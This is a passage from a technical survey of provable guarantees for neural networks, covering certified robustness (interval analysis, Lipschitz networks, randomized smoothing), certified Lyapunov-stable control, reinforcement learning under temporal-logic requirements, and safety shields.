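Other networks can do better than this one, but none can reach every radius below 1. If a network did, its output would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be zero at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network has the same value at both ends of an interval, there is a strictly smaller interval inside it for which the IBP range still includes that value. The IBP range for some interval strictly between −1 and 1 would therefore include zero, which contradicts the assumption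 because a successful proof needs an entirely positive range.

They prove a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. When points are spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, interval analysis cannot prove any such network robust at a fixed radius α once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, which is nine points for a radius of 0.5. A network with one hidden layer can always be robust on such data, so the limit comes from interval analysis.

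Mirman and colleagues think their results explain why certified networks are so much less accurate than ordinary ones. This claim goes further than their main theorem, because the theorem concerns all radii up to the limit, while the benchmarks use a fixed radius.

 

The theorem allows provable networks at any fixed radius below 1. Mirman and colleagues cite an earlier result that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate any continuous function, which implies that a provable network exists for a radius of 0.9 or 0.99. The theorem also does not cover verifiers stronger than interval analysis. For f(x) = 1 − |x|, splitting the interval at 0 is enough to improve the bound from 1 − 2r to 1 − r, because one ReLU term is then zero on each half.

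### Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing

Lipschitz networks avoid the problem because their architecture limits how sensitive the output is to the input. A function has Lipschitz constant K if changing the input by some distance changes the output by at most K times that distance. If the sign of the output f(x) gives the label, no change smaller than |f(x)|/K can alter the label. The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the network's constant, so if every layer has a constant of 1, the network's constant is at most 1. Computing the certificate then takes little more work than evaluating the network.

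In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, SortNet, a network of this type, reaches 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, well above the 35% plateau. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

The largest certified models discussed here are also Lipschitz networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes networks with 1 and 2 billion parameters trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their layers use rotations and reflections, which preserve distances, and shifts that move features to neighbouring positions. The 2-billion-parameter model reached 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A version trained for a radius of 1 reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy. On the smaller Tiny ImageNet, an earlier Lipschitz network with 1.1 billion parameters reached 23.2% certified accuracy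 at 36/255, while a LipNeXt model with 256 million parameters reached 35.0%.

These radii are not comparable with those in the table above because Hu and colleagues measure the total change to the image, as the square root of the sum of squared changes. Their radius of 36/255 allows one colour value to change by 36/255, or 1,296 values to change by 1/255 each. The table's radius of 2/255 allows all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to change by 2/255 each.

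Randomized smoothing works with almost any architecture, but its guarantee is statistical. The program adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the top label has probability at least p₀, and the runner-up has probability at most p₁. The label then stays the same within a radius of

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₀) − Φ⁻¹(p₁)),

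where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. The program has to estimate both probabilities from samples, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. It also covers the vote over noisy copies and not the original network's answer.

### Whether a certificate provides security

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. A certificate guarantees that the label will not change within some distance of the input, but not that the label is correct or that nobody has already tampered with the input. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same label would be certified as robust on every input.

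In the braking example, suppose a verifier certifies the correct label for a clean image of a pedestrian at a radius of 2/255. No attack within that radius can change the label. But an attacker who alters the image by 10/255 may get the network to report an empty road, and the verifier may certify that answer at 2/255 too. The car has no correct label to compare the answer with.

This objection shows that a certificate on a new image is weak evidence that the network's label is correct. It doesn't invalidate certified accuracy, which counts only test images that the network labels correctly. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search. They also note that the usual distance limits are unlikely to cover changes such as rotating the image.

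### From small neighbourhoods to a whole region

For a controller with only a few inputs, certified training can cover every state in a region instead of small neighbourhoods around examples. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called CT-BaB. The specification is stability, which means that from any starting state in a certain region, the system must settle at a chosen resting state, such as a drone hovering in place.

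The proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else. For every state x in a box B with V(x) below a threshold ρ, the next state x′ must stay in B and satisfy

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x),

where κ is a fixed positive fraction. If κ is 0.1, V falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps. A verifier only has to check one step from every state, because the same condition then applies to the next step.

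CT-BaB trains two networks together, one for the controller and one for V. It works as follows:

1. Divide B into smaller boxes, which serve as the training examples.
2. For each box, compute a sound upper bound on how badly any state in it violates the condition.
3. Adjust both networks to lower these bounds, along with the worst violations that an attack finds.
4. Split each box that still lacks a proof in two, along the dimension that gives the lowest loss, and repeat.
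5. After training, run a full verifier on the whole of B.

The bounds are tighter than IBP's because they use linear functions of the input, which preserve some of the dependence between units. The loss also needs a term that rewards a large stable region. Without it, training could satisfy the condition trivially by making V so large that hardly any states had V below ρ.

The hardest test was a simulated drone moving in a vertical plane, with a controller that receives sensor readings instead of the true state. The best earlier method trained on individual counterexamples, and its verification took 8.9 hours. CT-BaB cut this to 0.8 hours and proved stability for a region 164 times larger by volume, or about 1.9 times as wide in each of the eight dimensions. This region fills only about 0.1% of the volume of B.

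The faster verification depends on reusing the boxes from training. Training began with 44,032 boxes and ended with about 20 million, 94% of them already proved. When the verifier started from the undivided box B instead, it had not finished after 12 hours.

Of the methods in this section, CT-BaB comes closest to what Seshia and colleagues asked for, because its proof covers the controller and the system it controls together. It assumes that the equations of motion are known, and the guarantee comes from the final verifier run, which can fail. Shi and colleagues suggest further training if it does, but acknowledge that verification may be infeasible for systems with too many dimensions. Their largest system had eight dimensions. Splitting every dimension in half once produces 256 boxes for eight state variables, but 2^3,072 for the colour values of a single CIFAR-10 image.

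## Reinforcement learning under temporal-logic requirements

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving numerical rewards. The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. The agent doesn't know these probabilities. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions.

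To state what the agent must do, researchers often use linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for requirements over time. Its main operators are G ("always") and F ("eventually"). "Eventually reach the goal and never enter the hazard" becomes

F goal ∧ G ¬hazard,

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Every infinite run either satisfies the formula or violates it, and the best policy is the one most likely to satisfy it.

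### From a formula to a policy

Suppose an engineer writes a reward by hand instead, with +1 for every step at the goal and −5 for every step in the hazard. In an episode of fixed length, a shortcut that spends one step in the hazard and saves ten steps earns the agent an extra 10 − 5 = 5. The reward depends only on the current state, so an agent at the goal earns the same +1 per step whether or not it crossed the hazard on the way.

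The standard remedy, which Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, has four steps:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress. Here it needs three states: "under way", "goal reached" and "failed". Entering the hazard moves it to "failed" for good.
2. Combine the automaton with the MDP. The states of this product MDP are pairs, such as (square 14, "under way"), so a grid of 100 squares gives up to 300 of them.
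3. Reward the agent whenever the automaton is in an accepting state, here "goal reached".
4. Run an ordinary learning algorithm on the product.

An agent that has entered the hazard can never earn a reward again, so it no longer benefits from taking the shortcut. The learner doesn't need the transition probabilities to build the product of the MDP and the automaton. As Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) explain in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, a program can run the MDP and update the automaton alongside it.

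The automaton lets the reward depend on past events, but discounting can still make the agent prefer a route that is less likely to satisfy the formula. Most learning algorithms multiply a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. Suppose a short route takes 10 steps and has a 5% chance of ending in the hazard, while a safe route takes 100 steps. With γ = 0.99, and taking the value of starting at the goal as 1, the short route is worth 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.86 and the safe route 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. The agent takes the short route, although the safe one satisfies the formula with probability 1. The safe route has the higher value only if γ is above about 0.9994.

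That threshold depends on the MDP, which the agent doesn't know. Alur and colleagues point out that some methods are correct for a suitable discount factor but don't specify how to find it. A translation into discounted rewards is robust if any policy that is nearly optimal for the rewards is also nearly optimal for the requirement. Alur and colleagues prove that no such translation exists, even for plain "eventually" or "always" requirements.

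### What a finite number of samples can guarantee

For ordinary discounted rewards, some algorithms have a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. After a bounded number of samples, their policy is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that reinforcement learning for an LTL objective can have a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee if and only if, for some fixed N, the first N steps of a run always determine whether it satisfies the objective. "Reach the goal within 10 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the goal" and "never enter the hazard" do not, because a run that hasn't yet reached the goal or entered the hazard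 may still do so later.

Two mirror-image MDPs show why. In both, the agent begins in a start state with two actions, and at each step it has probability p of leaving that state permanently. In one MDP, the first action can lead only to the goal and the second only to a trap. In the other, these outcomes are swapped. The agent can't tell which MDP it is in until it leaves the start state.

The chance of seeing a move in N steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is one in a million, 10,000 steps show a move only about 1% of the time, and otherwise the agent has to guess. Yet the stakes could not be higher: the right action, repeated forever, reaches the goal with probability 1, and the wrong one with probability 0. The number of samples must be at least

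log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1 this is about 1.6 million when p is one in a million, and 1.6 billion when p is one in a billion. No finite number is enough for every p.

If the requirement is "within 10 steps", the right action succeeds with probability about 0.00001 and the wrong one with probability 0. Either choice is nearly optimal, so the agent doesn't need to tell them apart. If p is large enough for the choice to matter, the agent soon sees a move.

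The same argument applies to every formula that cannot always be decided within some fixed number of steps. Any such formula has a pattern of events that can repeat for any length of time without determining whether the formula is satisfied. Yang and colleagues make the agent go through this pattern while it waits, so that satisfying the formula depends on which exit it takes. They also ran existing LTL learning algorithms on the mirror-image example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and found that the number of samples needed for a reliable result rose steeply as p fell.

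Since no robot runs forever, engineers could set a deadline, which restores the guarantee by making the required number of samples finite. But a distant deadline can still require many samples. If the deadline is 10 million steps and p is one in a million, the right action almost certainly succeeds and the wrong one never does, so the agent again needs over a million samples.

### Ways around the theorem

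Perez and colleagues keep the original formula and give the algorithm one extra input, the recurrence time T, which is roughly the number of steps after which a run's behaviour so far shows what it will do forever. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and treats every action it has not tried often enough as leading to success, which makes the agent explore. It stops when the current policy can reach only well-sampled actions within T steps. They prove that the number of samples grows polynomially in T, 1/ε, and the numbers of states and actions.

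The difficulty now lies in T, which can be very large and has to be known in advance. In the mirror-image example with p at one in a million, T is about 3 million for ε = 0.05. Perez and colleagues also give an upper bound on T for cases where only the smallest transition probability is known, but it can be extremely loose. On their test grid, with 12 product states and four actions, T is 19, while the bound is about 22 billion.

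Even with the true T, the algorithm took about 40 minutes on this grid. The paper's formula requires about 71 million samples of a state-action pair before the algorithm treats it as known. This guarantees only that, with 90% confidence, the policy's chance of success is within 0.3 of the best possible. In practice, every observed policy was optimal, so the formula requires far more data than the task needs.

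Another option is to change the objective. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove that an objective is learnable if it is uniformly continuous, meaning that for every ε there is a horizon H such that any two runs that agree for H steps have scores within ε of each other. Discounted reward is uniformly continuous because late rewards hardly count. "Eventually reach the goal" is not, since two runs can agree for a million steps and still score 0 and 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It covers several objectives that earlier researchers introduced as substitutes for LTL, including reward machines, which combine an automaton with discounted rewards.

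A guarantee for a substitute objective does not extend to the formula. In the two-route example, a PAC algorithm with γ = 0.99 would reliably find the risky route.

Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) instead give up the fixed number of samples. Their algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* handles the requirement "eventually reach the goal" and works in stages. In stage k, it assumes that the smallest transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ and aims for an error and a failure probability of 1/2ᵏ each. The assumption eventually becomes true (at stage 20 if the real minimum is one in a million). The permitted error also eventually becomes smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best, so any policy within that error must be optimal. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail.

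From some stage on, the algorithm produces only optimal policies. But it cannot detect when it has reached that stage, so an engineer who stops it has no proof that the current policy is optimal. The experiments also show a gap between finding a good policy and confirming that it is good. Across nine standard benchmarks, the policies stopped improving at a median of stage 2. On one of them, a model of processes that compete for shared resources, the computed bounds on the success probability only began to converge around stage 16.

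### Measured success on robots

Most work on larger tasks reports success rates instead of proofs. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) tested *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (ACQL) on simulated robots with continuous movements. ACQL extends the standard construction by including the agent's current subgoal in the state, so the program can reuse a failed attempt as a successful example of reaching wherever the agent ended up. It also adds a second network that predicts the worst safety violation that will follow an action, and the policy picks the most rewarding action among those predicted to be safe.

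One of the five tasks was to reach a goal and never enter an obstacle region. Each method trained for 5 million steps with each of five random seeds, except the Logical Options Framework, which trained for 5 million steps per subgoal. Each seed then had 16 test runs of 1,000 steps each. The table shows the share of test runs that met the requirement.

| Simulated robot | ACQL | Logical Options Framework | Reward machine |
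|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 100% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Quadcopter | 95.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| Four-legged "ant" | 85.0% | 8.8% | 3.8% |

The Logical Options Framework, an earlier method, penalises each unsafe step by 1,000, which evidently wasn't enough to keep the robots out of the obstacle region. Both additions in ACQL improved its success rate. Removing the reuse of failed attempts reduced its average success rate over four of the tasks from 91.5% to 12.9%. Replacing the worst violation with the usual sum of safety costs reduced success on the tasks with obstacles from 75.4% to 4.6%.

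Manganaris and colleagues proved that their method converges in the limit when the numbers of states and actions are finite. The theorem doesn't cover the trained networks, because the robots have continuous states and the training was finite. The ant's 85% success rate means that 12 of 80 test runs failed. A policy the team trained for a robot arm in a storage cabinet succeeded in all 16 simulated runs and also worked on the real arm, which is encouraging, but the test was small.

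Sometimes the specification itself makes learning hard. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that finds the subtask at which the agent keeps failing and tightens the specification there. In one test, the target region included a room the agent could not leave. AutoSpec shrank the target to the area that successful runs had reached, and the success rate rose from 15% to 85%.

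Every run that satisfies a specification refined by AutoSpec provably also satisfies the original. The proof covers only the relation between the two specifications, so how often the policy satisfies either one has to be measured. In randomly generated worlds of 100 rooms, refinement raised the success rate from about 20% to about 60% and the average computing time from 240 to 390 seconds. The overall success rate is the product of the subtask success rates, so four subtasks with 88% success each give an overall rate of about 60%. AutoSpec also depends on the underlying learning algorithm. Refinement failed with an algorithm that spread its exploration over all subtasks at once, because some subtasks had no successful runs to learn from.

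### Safety during learning

All these results concern the policy at the end of training. During training, the agent in the mirror-image example may learn about the trap by falling into it, and ACQL takes some random actions. Such behavior is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road.

A shield can block dangerous actions both during and after training. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. An engineer provides a safety specification and a simplified model of the environment, which lists the possible results of each action but needs no probabilities. A program then treats the problem as a game in which the environment may make any move the model allows. It computes the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever. The shield permits an action only if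 every state it could lead to is in this region.

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in and 0 to 1 litre flows out each second. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The agent tries to save energy without knowing how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. From 94 litres, three seconds of inflow could fill the tank, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93. An alarm at 100 litres would be too late.

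A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. If it replaces unsafe choices, the agent may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the specification holds at every step, whatever the learning algorithm does, as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield blocks no more than necessary, given the environment behavior the model allows.

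The shield guarantees that the agent never enters the hazard, but not that it eventually reaches the goal, since an agent that stands still forever may be safe. Building the shield also requires knowledge that, by the PAC theorem, the learner cannot be guaranteed to learn from samples. In the mirror-image example, if the model allows either action to lead to the trap, no action is safe and no shield exists. An engineer who knows which action is dangerous can build one without any samples.

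For continuous systems such as drones, engineers compute a safety envelope from the equations of motion and use it in place of the winning region.

### When the model or the sensors are wrong

If the tank's inflow can reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres may overflow the tank, and the shield will permit it. The construction also treats any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, because the proof only has to cover environments that fit the model. In the tank example, the shield therefore stops blocking actions once it detects such behaviour. A real system would then need a separate response, such as switching to a verified backup controller.

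Building the model also takes work. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes TEMPEST as the only available tool known to its authors that computes shields for probabilistic environments. The paper extends TEMPEST to games with multiple players and reports that several barriers still make it hard to add a shield to an existing learning setup.

An accurate model doesn't help if the shield is given the wrong state. If the tank holds 96 litres but the sensor reads 90, the shield lets the agent open the valve, and the level can reach 102. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) presents a shield that accounts for such errors without a precise model of perception. Its weaker guarantee is that, after a permitted action, there is very likely some way to continue that keeps the agent safe with a certain probability for a limited number of steps.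 In a case study, this shield could make unsafe states less likely than shields that assume perfect perception. The paper also notes that shields in general can lead an agent into "stuck" states, where no action is permitted.

Conformal methods estimate perception errors from past data and assume that new data will be similar. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) warns that the agent's own control can break this assumption, because a new policy may take the agent to states where perception works differently. It argues that a meaningful guarantee requires an accurate model of perception uncertainty. For a camera on a road, building such a model is close to the problem that led Seshia and his co-authors to avoid writing a specification in terms of pixels.

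### Provably safe deep reinforcement learning

In 2022, Seshia and his co-authors wrote that provably safe, end-to-end deep reinforcement learning "has yet to be achieved". "End-to-end" usually means one network turns raw sensor data, such as camera images, directly into actions.

Parts of correct-by-construction design now exist. A shield can make a deep learning agent provably safe throughout training if the model is correct and the state is known. Ambadkar and colleagues cite CLAPS, a 2023 method that learns neural policies with formal guarantees for the same family of specifications they use. Certified training has produced stability proofs for neural controllers of systems with up to eight dimensions.

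But none of these results covers a policy that acts on camera images in an unknown environment. The shields for imperfect perception come closest, but the probabilities they provide depend on how well the perception errors have been measured. Manganaris and colleagues leave partly observable environments to future work, and *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* still calls safety a central challenge for real-world use. The 2022 statement therefore still seems right for end-to-end systems, but now too pessimistic for agents with a known state and a trustworthy model.
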